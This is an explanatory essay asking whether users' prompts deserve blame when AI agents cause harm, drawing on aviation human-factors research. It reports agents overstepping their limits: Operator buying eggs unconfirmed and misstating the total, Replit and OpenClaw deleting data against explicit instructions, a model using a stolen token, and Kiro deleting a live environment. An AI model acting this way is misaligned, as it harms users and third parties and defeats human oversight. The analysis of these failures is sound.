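# Blaming the User's Prompt When an AI Agent Causes Harm

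## What it means to blame the prompt

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or buying goods, as well as writing text. Its user gives it a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. Sometimes the agent then deletes files or spends money against the user's wishes, and companies, onlookers and quite often the users themselves respond that the user should have written a clearer instruction or given the agent less access. Blaming the prompt means explaining the harm mainly by what the user wrote, allowed or failed to check.

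### A dozen eggs

Early in 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that works a web browser on the user's behalf. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), his account in The Washington Post, says that Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to run the search. It first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart, and stopped sending updates. He walked away from the computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43. It reported the order only afterwards and gave the wrong total, $19.68.

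OpenAI blamed Operator rather than the prompt. It told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which require it to ask the user before any purchase. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and on better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. Since the vendor (the company that sells or supplies the agent) accepted that its product was at fault, nobody had to argue over Fowler's share of the blame. A case could still be made against him, and it is worth setting out because vendors and onlookers have made the same case against other users over much larger losses.

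### From instruction to action

Several things stood between Fowler's sentence and the order on Instacart, and he controlled only some of them.

Fowler's own words were one part of the model's input. Another was a set of standing rules, which a vendor, an employer or a user writes once and the model reads with every task. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, published part of OpenAI's standing rules for Operator, which Johann Rehberger had obtained. OpenAI instructed the model to ask for final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but not to ask before adding items to a cart. Fowler's remark about adding eggs to see the price therefore asked for nothing that needed his confirmation, but submitting the order did need it.

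The model then interprets the task using the words, the rules and a picture of the web page, and picks its next click. This is the hardest stage for a user to inspect. Fowler could reconstruct much of what Operator had done on Instacart, but he remained unsure why it made the purchase.

An agent's action may have to pass a permission check before it takes effect. Permission settings determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are barred. Whether a rule actually constrains the agent depends on what enforces it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with the rule files that users write, because the model reads them as context. The surrounding software, however, applies permission settings whatever the model decides.

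Operator's safeguard on purchases seems to have been mostly of the weaker kind. OpenAI had trained and instructed the model to send an approval request, a message asking the user to allow an action, but the request went out only if the model produced it. OpenAI had measured this type of failure before Fowler ran into it. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report from January of that year, reports that in a test on 607 risky tasks, the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have, so it failed to ask about one time in twelve. The test may overstate the problem, since OpenAI thought a similar score for Operator's successor was an underestimate. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the successor's rate as 91.0% overall and 100% for financial transactions.

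Finally, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, tokens or account roles that determine what it can technically change. Fowler logged in to grocery services so that Operator could compare prices. He did not consider at the time that the logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. From then on, the agent could pay, regardless of what anyone had written in a prompt or rule.

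The problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0% without a written confirmation policy and 7.4% with one. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI built these tests to provoke errors, so the results don't measure how often agents make unwanted purchases for ordinary shoppers. They do show that a written rule can greatly change an agent's behaviour without preventing every failure.

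### Wording, permissions, supervision

People who fault the user tend to run together three complaints that concern different parts of this path. (The habit has a precedent in "pilot error", a verdict on accidents that human-factors research came to reject as an explanation.)

One complaint is that the wording was poor. Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and head of AI at Tesla, said on the podcast No Priors in 2026 that "everything is a skill issue". A news item, gentic.news' *Andrej Karpathy*, quotes him on the missing skill, and he faults himself for not having given "good enough instructions to the agents". Karpathy was talking about agents that fail to get work done, which is less serious than agents that do damage, but the phrase is easy to apply to both. In Fowler's case, it means that he should have added "and don't buy anything".

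Another complaint is that the permissions were too broad. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) finds this complaint in every post-mortem, or written account of what went wrong in such an incident and what changed afterwards. Huang reads each one as effectively an attempt to identify who made the mistake of giving the agent too much authority. Fowler had given the agent access to accounts that could spend his money.

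The remaining complaint is that nobody was watching, and Fowler had indeed left the room, or at least the computer.

All three accurately describe what Fowler did, but the remedies they imply differ in how likely they were to save him $31.43. Removing the saved cards would have made the purchase impossible, unless Operator had found another way to pay. Staying at the screen might have prevented it, if he had recognised the checkout page and taken over in time. The extra sentence is the least certain remedy, because OpenAI had already given the model a rule to ask before buying and the model bought anyway. The model might have been more likely to follow a prohibition in the user's own words than a general rule, but that is a guess.

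Fowler could also have replied that the grocery services tied price comparison to accounts that held payment cards, so he could not give Operator the access it needed without also giving it access to a card. OpenAI described Operator's tasks as proceeding "under the direction and oversight of the user", but much of an agent's appeal is that the user doesn't have to watch it. OpenAI, not Fowler, decided where the product required supervision, and could have required it on Instacart. Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on certain sensitive sites, including email, when the user became inactive or left the page, but on Instacart Operator evidently carried on without Fowler.

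The complaints need different defences. A carefully written prompt does not answer the objection that the agent had the password to a live database, and tight permissions do not excuse an instruction that nobody could have followed.

### Silent, ambiguous and explicit instructions

How much there is to the complaint about wording depends on what the user had written about the action that caused the harm.

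Often the prompt does not mention the harmful action at all, just as Fowler's did not mention buying. No user could list everything an agent must not do. Some omissions are still the user's fault. A shopper who wants brown eggs but doesn't say so can hardly complain about getting white ones. Omitting any mention of a costly or irreversible step is different. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, uses the term "under-escalation" for cases where an agent goes ahead when it should have sought permission, for instance before deleting files. On that view, the gap in the prompt is a reason for the agent to ask.

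OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work largely to eagerness to finish the task and to a habit of treating actions as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. In one simulated task, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and GPT-6 Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Behaviour this serious was rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. Still, it is hard to see what the user should have written, because people think of an instruction like "Do not use other services' credentials" only after such an event.

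In other cases the instruction does address the point but can be read in more than one way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine which sequence of actions the user intended. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends partly on its context. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a request to "clear" notifications, which might mean to archive, delete, publish or resolve them. In five test cases with wording of this sort, no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user.

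The complaint about wording is strongest here, since a better verb would have settled the matter. But a person who writes "clear" usually has one meaning in mind and does not notice the others. This is misread intent, a gap between what the user wanted and what the agent took the instruction to mean, and the agent could have closed it by asking a single question. It can also be hard to tell an ambiguous prompt from a silent one. Someone determined to fault Fowler could argue that "eggs I can have delivered" hints at a delivery, though the word "find" strains that reading.

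Some users wrote exactly the instructions the critic wants, and the agent still broke them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents by how the interaction between person and system failed. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had explicitly told it to make no changes. Huang notes that he had written key limits in capital letters. A researcher at Meta told OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent removed more than 200 emails before she could stop it.

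These cases are famous and may not be typical, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found the same pattern across 20,574 real coding sessions. It classified 38.33% of the misalignment episodes as violations of an explicit constraint and 26.95% as misread intent. Even among the misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt only 44.10% of the time.

The complaint about wording is weakest against these users because they had already written the kind of prompt their critics recommend. Critics could only ask for more emphasis, and typing an instruction in capital letters doesn't prevent an agent from violating it. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others. A critic may answer that the founder should have known this and locked the database. That may be right, but a critic who says so is objecting to the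 agent's permissions and conceding that the wording was not at fault.

The original complaint is still partly right. Anthropic advises keeping rule files under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other. A user who puts an explicit prohibition on line 400, below another rule that contradicts it, has still written the file badly.

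The egg purchase fits two of these headings, depending on which instructions count. Fowler's prompt didn't mention buying, so anyone who judges the case by the prompt alone finds an omission by the user. But OpenAI's standing rules covered buying explicitly, so anyone who considers all the instructions the model had finds a broken rule, which is roughly how OpenAI described it.

### Three senses of "responsible"

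The word "responsible" also confuses arguments over such cases, because it can mean that someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it, or has to repair it or pay for it.

Causing harm is the least demanding of these. Operator's click on the order button caused the purchase, and so did Fowler's login and OpenAI's imperfect training of the model. Naming one cause doesn't rule out the others. Blame usually also requires that a person could have foreseen the harm and had a fair chance to avoid it, so a storm that causes damage deserves no blame. Whether Fowler deserved blame for logging in depends on whether a customer should expect an agent to skip a confirmation that its vendor built it to request. The duty to pay can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when parents replace a window their child has broken. With the eggs, OpenAI accepted the mistake, but the charge went on Fowler's card,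 and his column mentions no refund.

Strictly, "You should have told it not to buy" is a claim that the missing instruction caused the purchase, which is doubtful in the Operator case. Listeners take it as blaming the user, and can easily go on to conclude that the user should pay. Even if the missing instruction did cause the purchase, it takes a further argument to show that the user is to blame, and another to show that the user should pay.

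The senses of blaming the prompt differ more when the harm reaches outsiders. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. One agent in their collection was testing what it could do with a booking system when it removed another member from a waitlist, and it could not restore the place. That member had written no prompt, granted no access and had no agent to watch. When a failure lies in what people could see, stop or undo, Wang and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the deployment. That may be the user or the vendor, but in workplaces it is often the deploying organisation, the employer or business that uses the agent and decides what it can access.

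## How human-factors research rejected "pilot error" as an explanation

People blamed whoever was nearest the damage long before AI agents existed, and the military pilots of the 1940s are a well-documented case. The US Army Air Forces usually made engineers responsible for preventing accidents caused by broken parts or poor maintenance. Accidents caused by a pilot's mistake went to the people in charge of selection, training and operations, who could choose better pilots or drill the ones they had. Nobody had to ask whether the cockpit had contributed to the mistake.

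In 1947, psychologist Paul Fitts and Captain Richard Jones of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field, Ohio, reported on 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes their premise that many accidents result directly from "the manner in which equipment is designed" and from its position in the cockpit. The report became a founding text of human-factors research, the study of how people perform with machines and how to build machines that suit them. The field calls the person at the controls the operator, a term unrelated to OpenAI's product of that name.

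### 460 errors with the controls

Fitts and Jones gathered their evidence from pilots rather than from accident files. From late 1945, their laboratory asked pilots to describe in detail a mistake they had made or had watched someone else make. Their companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), describes the procedure. Interviewers questioned fifty pilots individually, recording everything on magnetic wire, and then another fifty in groups of five to ten. They also distributed printed forms to serving pilots and to former pilots at universities. For the companion report, they accepted only detailed factual accounts from the pilot who had made the mistake or from an eyewitness, and they took every account anonymously. Anonymity probably made pilots much more willing to report mistakes they had little reason to admit to a commander, such as raising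 a bomber's wheels on the runway.

*Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper story evidently about the control study, breaks the errors down by type. Half were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, such as moving a control too far or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were due to forgetting. In the rest, the pilot moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident or could not reach it.

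The errors clustered around particular controls. About a fifth involved the handles that controlled engine power. Pilots had to move these in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had them arranged in that order. In one error in eight, pilots confused the flap control with the wheel control. Most aircraft had the two in the same area, and sometimes they were the same shape.

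Fitts and Jones were trying to dispel the very conclusion that the newspaper put in its headline. They concluded that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made such errors, and that better design and placement of the controls could substantially reduce the errors. They proposed standard layouts, simpler controls, controls arranged in the order of use, and interlocks, which block an action at the wrong moment. Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator whom the newspaper interviewed, also wanted standard cockpits, as well as more training, and evidently saw no conflict between the two.

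The study collected errors that pilots remembered and were willing to describe, so its percentages are shares of those anecdotes and don't measure how often each error happened or killed anyone. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, classes this kind of survey among the techniques for finding and defining problems, as distinct from carefully controlled experiments. The two men also began with the belief that design was at fault. The clustering of the errors counts in their favour, because carelessness should produce mistakes all over the cockpit, and these pilots kept making them at the same few handles.

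*Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) reprints a B-29 pilot's account of a flight on which engine number one began to backfire. The pilot told the flight engineer to clear it, and the engineer, in a hurry, shut down engine number four. He sat facing the tail, so engine number one was on his right, but its control was on his left. The pilot mentioned the backward seat and also called the engineer "a green man". Both were true, but an accident board of the old sort would have blamed the engineer's inexperience and looked no further. Drawing on experiments, Fitts wrote that minor design changes frequently improved performance more than months of intensive training or careful screening did.

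### 270 errors with the instruments

The companion report also sorted 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals into nine classes. The largest class, at 18%, involved instruments with several pointers or with a pointer and a numbered dial behind a window. Reversals made up 17%. For example, a pilot misread which way the aircraft was banking and made the bank worse when trying to correct it. Misunderstood signals and illegible markings accounted for 14% each, and mistaking one instrument for another accounted for 13%. In another 9%, the pilot trusted an instrument that was not working. The rest involved misread scales, bodily illusions and forgetting to look at an instrument.

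Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, and in most altimeter errors the pilot believed he was higher than he was. The instrument used three pointers on one small dial to cover some 40,000 feet in steps of 20. One B-29 pilot practising night landings misread it and flew into the ground short of the runway, but the plane bounced back into the air and he landed safely. Another man, who had taken the controls from a copilot just in time, said that such a mistake "might seem extremely stupid" but that he had seen it before.

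First pilots had made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets 48. The U.S. Air Force report concluded that no class of pilot or level of experience was exempt, and that proper design should make it possible to eliminate most of the errors, though the redesign would have to wait for much more research. Four decades later, *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions for people driving cars and using computers. The classes of control error carried over better than the classes of instrument error, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

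### Chapanis and the rubber wheel

The best-known story from this period is about Alphonse Chapanis, the first psychologist at the Aero Medical Laboratory. According to Walsh, B-17s and other aircraft were crashing on landing at a mysteriously high rate, even though they had no mechanical faults and their pilots were well trained. Chapanis noticed that the controls for the flaps (the hinged wing panels that help an aircraft fly slowly) and the landing gear were nearly identical and sat side by side. He put a small rubber-tired wheel on the gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever, and pilots almost entirely stopped confusing the two. The Association for Psychological Science's profile of him also describes B-17s crashing on landing.

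*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) gives a better account, with the important difference that the pilots and copilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s had already landed. They meant to raise the flaps but retracted the wheels instead. In 1943 Chapanis compared these aircraft with the C-47, whose flap and wheel controls were apart and worked quite differently, and whose copilots never made the mistake. This comparison is the persuasive part of the story because it comes close to an experiment, with similar airmen doing a similar task using different controls.

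The evidence that the fix worked is weaker. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, but he gives no counts, and he wrote half a century later, largely from recollection and correspondence. Several types of aircraft received the fix, but not the whole fleet. When pilots described their mistakes to Fitts and Jones after the war, confusing the flap and wheel controls was still the second most common error, though some of those accounts may have described wartime flights. Others besides Chapanisیworked on equipment design during the war, including Joseph Weitz of the School of Aviation Medicine, whom Fitts credits with research on the coding of control knobs.

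None of this refutes the diagnosis, but it doesn't supply a ready-made remedy for AI agents either. Users can't learn to recognize a prompt by touch, as pilots can with a shaped lever, and the same prompt can lead to different actions.

### Why investigators stop at the pilot

Accident reports went on blaming pilots even though design produced so many errors. David Woods, who studied how people work with complex systems, and Richard Cook, who worked in anaesthesia, take up this puzzle in *Perspectives on Human Error*. They treat "human error" as covering both what shaped the operator's behaviour before the accident and what shapes the judgement of everyone who looks back on it.

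One early example predates aircraft. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found wide differences among observers generally. These arose because the method required observers to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw in a telescope, and dismissing Kinnebrook had not made it more precise.

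According to Woods and Cook, the search for a cause tends to stop at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently. In aviation, that person was the pilot. Investigators could show that the aircraft was flyable, that other pilots had flown it successfully and that the necessary information had been available in the cockpit. All of this was true, so blaming the pilot looked like a finding of fact.

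The "pilot error" explanation leaves out the fact that the investigators knew how the flight ended. In experiments on outcome bias, two groups judge the same decision from the same facts, but one group is told of a bad outcome and the other of a neutral one. The group told of the bad outcome judges the decision more harshly. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when the patient had been harmed and as up to standard when the patient had not.

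Hindsight bias is a related error in judging what people could have known. Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an event, told some of them how it had turned out, and asked everyone to estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Warning people about the bias did not remove it. Later experiments found that people overestimate what others could have foreseen and misremember what they themselves expected.

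Together these biases account for much of the appeal of "should have". "The pilot should have checked which lever it was" doesn't explain why this pilot, on this flight, did not check, even though checking might well have prevented anyone from being hurt. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the next pilot will check. The statement also singles out one lever from the dozens of things a pilot might have checked, and people know which one to single out only because the accident happened.

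Woods and Cook offered local rationality as an alternative to "pilot error." People use what they know to pursue their goals, but they notice only part of what is in front of them, recall only part of what they know, and often have goals that conflict. An action can therefore be wrong even if it was reasonable from the person's point of view at the time, and investigators need to find out why it seemed reasonable. For example, Geoffrey Fowler had asked only for the price of eggs when he walked away from his computer. His decision to leave looks foolish mainly to people who know he was later billed.

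This is a rule for investigating. As a claim about human nature, it may be too generous, because people sometimes act against their own better judgement. The experiments support the narrower claim that anyone who knows the outcome is a poor judge of how obvious the danger was.

### The sharp end and the blunt end

Pilots, nurses and others who work directly with a hazardous process are at what the psychologist James Reason called the sharp end. The regulators, managers and suppliers who control their resources and set their constraints are at the blunt end. In Reason's account, which Woods and Cook adopt, an accident in a complex system requires several small failures at once. Many of these exist at the blunt end long before the accident, and the operator adds the last one. Even the cockpit errors of the 1940s usually did no harm by themselves, because pilots often caught them in time.

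Sidney Dekker's manual for investigators, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, is based on this idea. It contrasts an "old view", in which human error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. Dekker calls the old view the bad apple theory. It holds that the system is basically safe and needs protection from a few unreliable people.

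One of his cases concerns a VIP jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. Prosecutors charged the pilots because they had dismissed a warning light as a false alarm and had not switched on the seatbelt sign when the descent began, although the procedures recommended it. But the airline and its maintenance organisation had given the pilots a defective aircraft, and it had been flying with the fault for so long that they were used to the light. Slowing down would have prevented the oscillations, though this was not in any manual or checklist. As for the seatbelts, passengers on such jets usually employ the pilot and expect to walk about and hold meetings.

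Dekker also observes that after an accident, organisations tend to add a rule that would have prevented that particular accident. As rules accumulate, they fit the work less well and people stop reading them. One airline vice president described senior captains who had stopped updating their manuals and still survived to retirement. Users who add a line to an agent's rule file after every mishap are responding as these organisations do.

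Dekker also explains why people still hold the bad apple theory despite its failures. Organisations can avoid expensive changes and save face by presenting the accident as a local lapse. Professionals find the theory flattering, because they take pride in being responsible and so assume that they had as much power as responsibility. Dekker quotes an airline captain who plainly thought this way: "If I didn't do it, it didn't happen." He replies that individual responsibility does not always come with individual authority.

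The vocabulary fits AI agents fairly well. A user who types a prompt is at the sharp end, and the vendor and the deploying organisation are at the blunt end. One large difference is that the B-29's engineer shut down the wrong engine himself, whereas Fowler did not click the order button. Fowler's supposed failure was in supervising the agent, and the classic treatment of supervision came from industrial automation.

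### Watching a machine that usually works

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers consider operators unreliable and try to replace them with automation, yet rely on them for the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. These are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

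People do badly at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it, for reasons that have little to do with effort. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when abnormal conditions call for more skill than usual. The operator must also work out the current state of a process that they were not controlling.

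Bainbridge adds that if designers gave a decision to the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, or weigh them faster, then even a diligent person cannot check that decision properly in real time. The person monitoring the system can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

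Roscoe concluded from similar observations about human watchkeeping that machines should monitor people, rather than the reverse. He called this once radical idea a cornerstone of modern system design. Products that ask the user to watch an agent as it works have gone back to the older arrangement. Supervision still has some value, since a person who happens to be looking can stop a purchase. But a vendor that relies on continuous attention as a safeguard is relying on something psychologists have known to be scarce since the 1940s.

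### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish extended the argument from performance to blame in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can serve the opposite purpose and take the moral and legal blame, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

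One of her cases is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and largely kept it there. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

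Elish accepts that the pilot's inputs were wrong, but she asks how two copilots (the captain was resting when the emergency began) came to be so unprepared. Automation had flown almost all of their hours at cruising altitude, so they had little chance to practise manual flying there. French investigators found that the crew had received no training for that situation at high altitude. They also found that the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to accept, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Much of the public discussion nevertheless blamed the pilots' incompetence. Elish argues that automation had spread control over the flight among pilots, software and designers, but people still looked for one responsible person.

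The term "crumple zone" is easy to overuse. It doesn't apply to a person who had real control and fair warning. Deciding whether it applies takes evidence about what the person could see and stop. Aviation has public investigators to gather that evidence, but most users of AI agents don't.

### Carelessness and the substitution test

If this way of thinking is carried far enough, nobody is to blame for anything. An investigator can trace the pilot's error to the cockpit, and the cockpit to a designer with a deadline, whose manager's decisions also made sense in the circumstances. Dekker is open to this objection because he tells investigators that an explanation resting on negligence or complacency is probably unfinished, yet some pilots do fly drunk. People who expect no consequences may also take less care. That worry is reasonable, even if the studies of the 1940s give little support to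 carelessness as an explanation of cockpit errors.

The standard reply is called "just culture". Reason used the phrase in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) for a workplace where people feel safe reporting mistakes but also know which conduct is unacceptable. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned it into a scheme that many hospitals and airlines adopted. Under the scheme, people who slip, meaning to do one thing but doing another, should get support and a better design. People who drift into a risky habit without seeing the risk should get coaching. People who are reckless, consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, should be punished. The scheme deliberately ignores how bad the outcome was, so a nurse whose slip kills a patient is treated the same as one whose slip does no harm, and a reckless colleague is punished even if nobody is hurt.

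To tell an ordinary mistake from a blameworthy one, Reason recommends the substitution test, which he took from Neil Johnston, a human-factors researcher and airline pilot. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether the substitute would have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is probably not, blaming the individual achieves nothing, because the next person in the job will do the same. If the substitute would have acted differently, the investigator still has to ask whether the individual lacked training or experience before concluding that there was negligence.

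Under the test, Chapanis's bomber crews were clearly not to blame, because other crews with the same levers made the same mistake, but a pilot who had been drinking would not be excused.

The substitution test has two weaknesses. First, the peers who imagine themselves in the seat usually know what happened, and the 1991 experiment showed that expertise did not protect anaesthesiologists from outcome bias. A fair version would describe the situation to them and stop before the accident. Second, a bad habit passes the test once everybody shares it. If every crew had been ignoring the light in the VIP jet, a substitute crew would have ignored it too. Defenders of the test can reply that the habit is then the organisation's problem, and that punishing one crew would not fix it. That is right, but excusing the crew does not make the habit any safer.

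Choosing the peer is difficult for users of AI agents because, unlike pilots, they don't hold licences or train to a common standard. Fowler passes the test easily because most customers would have done the same. For an engineer who leaves an agent the password to a live database, the result depends on whether the engineer is compared with a cautious database administrator or with a close colleague, who may well have done the same.

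## Blaming the permission settings after the AWS Kiro outage

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was using Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS makes and sells. The engineer's account had unexpectedly broad access to a live system, which put them in much the same position as the engineer who leaves an agent a database password. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, then went down in one region. Amazon called the cause "user error".

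### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The employee was describing two recent outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

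In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon denied that AI had caused the interruption and blamed "misconfigured access controls", specifically an engineer's role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, so Amazon was, strictly speaking, blaming the agent's credentials, not Kiro's own permission settings. It said the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that no customer had inquired about the interruption and that the report of a second event was "entirely false". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon said that the fault had affected one of its two regions in mainland China and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

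The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the newspaper's sources described what Kiro did, while Amazon described why Kiro was able to do it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted a production environment, a live system that customers depend on.

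"User error" also suggests a customer who misused a product, but this user worked for Amazon, as did the people who built Kiro and, presumably, whoever set up the role. Amazon was both the vendor and the deploying organisation. Its leaders had set a goal that 80% of developers use Kiro every week, according to Engadget, and were tracking adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which Kiro worked properly. That doesn't make the explanation false, and the anonymous employees may have had grievances about a tool their managers were pressing on them.

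The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon posted a post-mortem internally. It might settle the matter, but Amazon has not published it. Outsiders don't know what the engineer asked Kiro to do, who configured the role, or why the service took 13 hours to come back. They also don't know whether anyone approved the deletion, which matters most for judging the engineer.

### Settings, approval requests and credentials

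Suppose a coding agent writes a command that would delete an environment. The software around the model checks the command against the permission settings and, if they require it, asks the user for approval. If the user agrees, the command goes to the cloud service with the user's credentials, and the service checks whether the user's role allows deletion. The result of that check is the same whether the user or the agent wrote the command. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* describes Kiro as having its operator's permissions, and AWS's *Privacy and security*, a page of the Kiro manual, warns that the agent may be able to access AWS credentials stored on the user's computer.

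Permission settings fail when a command takes a form that nobody foresaw. The same manual page describes a list of trusted commands, which Kiro runs without asking. Kiro checked only the beginning of a command, so a user who trusted everything starting with "npm", a common programming tool, also trusted whatever the agent added to the end of the line. The manual puts "full responsibility on you" for choosing the patterns carefully. AWS's *Permissions* describes a newer system in which Kiro splits a chained command into its parts and checks each one. The user's supposed carelessness with patterns was therefore partly a flaw in Kiro that AWS could fix.

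Approval requests fail when the person reading them can't tell what approving will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. Programmers can often judge such a command, but other people typically can't. Even a programmer may not be able to tell from the command which other services depend on what it will delete.

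Credentials impose a firmer limit, but a crude one. An engineer who repairs live systems needs a role that can change them, and such a role will often permit serious damage too. The cloud service has no information about the engineer's intended task, so it can't limit the role to the changes that task requires.

Amazon's explanation doesn't account for how the deletion got past Kiro's approval check. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", and then that the engineer's role was broader than expected. But a broad role only affects what the agent can do once someone approves a command. It doesn't turn off approval requests. If Kiro did ask, someone approved the command, perhaps without realising that it would delete anything. If Kiro didn't ask, someone had probably told it to trust such commands, or Amazon's internal version worked differently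 from the one it described. Kiro might also have edited a configuration file, which led another automated system to carry out the deletion.

Amazon's description of the defaults is only partly right. *Kiro Chat Complete Documentation*, a third-party copy of the manual from around the time of the outage, lists "Autopilot" as the default mode, in which Kiro could change files and make design decisions "without asking for approval at each step". According to the same copy, though, Kiro asked before running a terminal command unless the user had chosen to trust that command. Deleting an environment would most likely require a command, so Amazon's description is probably right about the deletion.

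The Verge reports that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off before it could push changes, and that a human error gave it more access than expected. This helps Amazon's case, because an overly broad role would have removed that safeguard if Amazon enforced the two-person rule through its roles. But that would not explain what happened to Kiro's own request to the engineer.

In the current manual, AWS's *Managing tool permissions* suggests making Kiro ask before every use of its AWS tool when working with production resources, and another AWS page tells users never to trust all tools in production. An engineer who knew of this advice and ignored it would deserve some blame. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether that happened, or whether the advice was in the manual by December.

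### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right that the danger didn't depend on AI. Anyone with that role could have made the deletion by hand, and a faulty script could have done the same damage. A much more serious AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Alexa, among others. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software.

However, the argument shows only that another tool or person could have deleted the environment, not how likely that was. With a conventional tool, a person would have decided whether to delete it, whereas here Kiro did. Johnston's substitution test can help assess that decision if we replace Kiro with a competent engineer who has the same role and the same problem to fix. Rebuilding a broken environment from scratch is a reasonable repair on a test system, and a tired engineer might have mistaken the live system for a test one.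 But if most engineers would have stopped to check before deleting a live service, then Kiro's decision is part of the explanation, along with the role.

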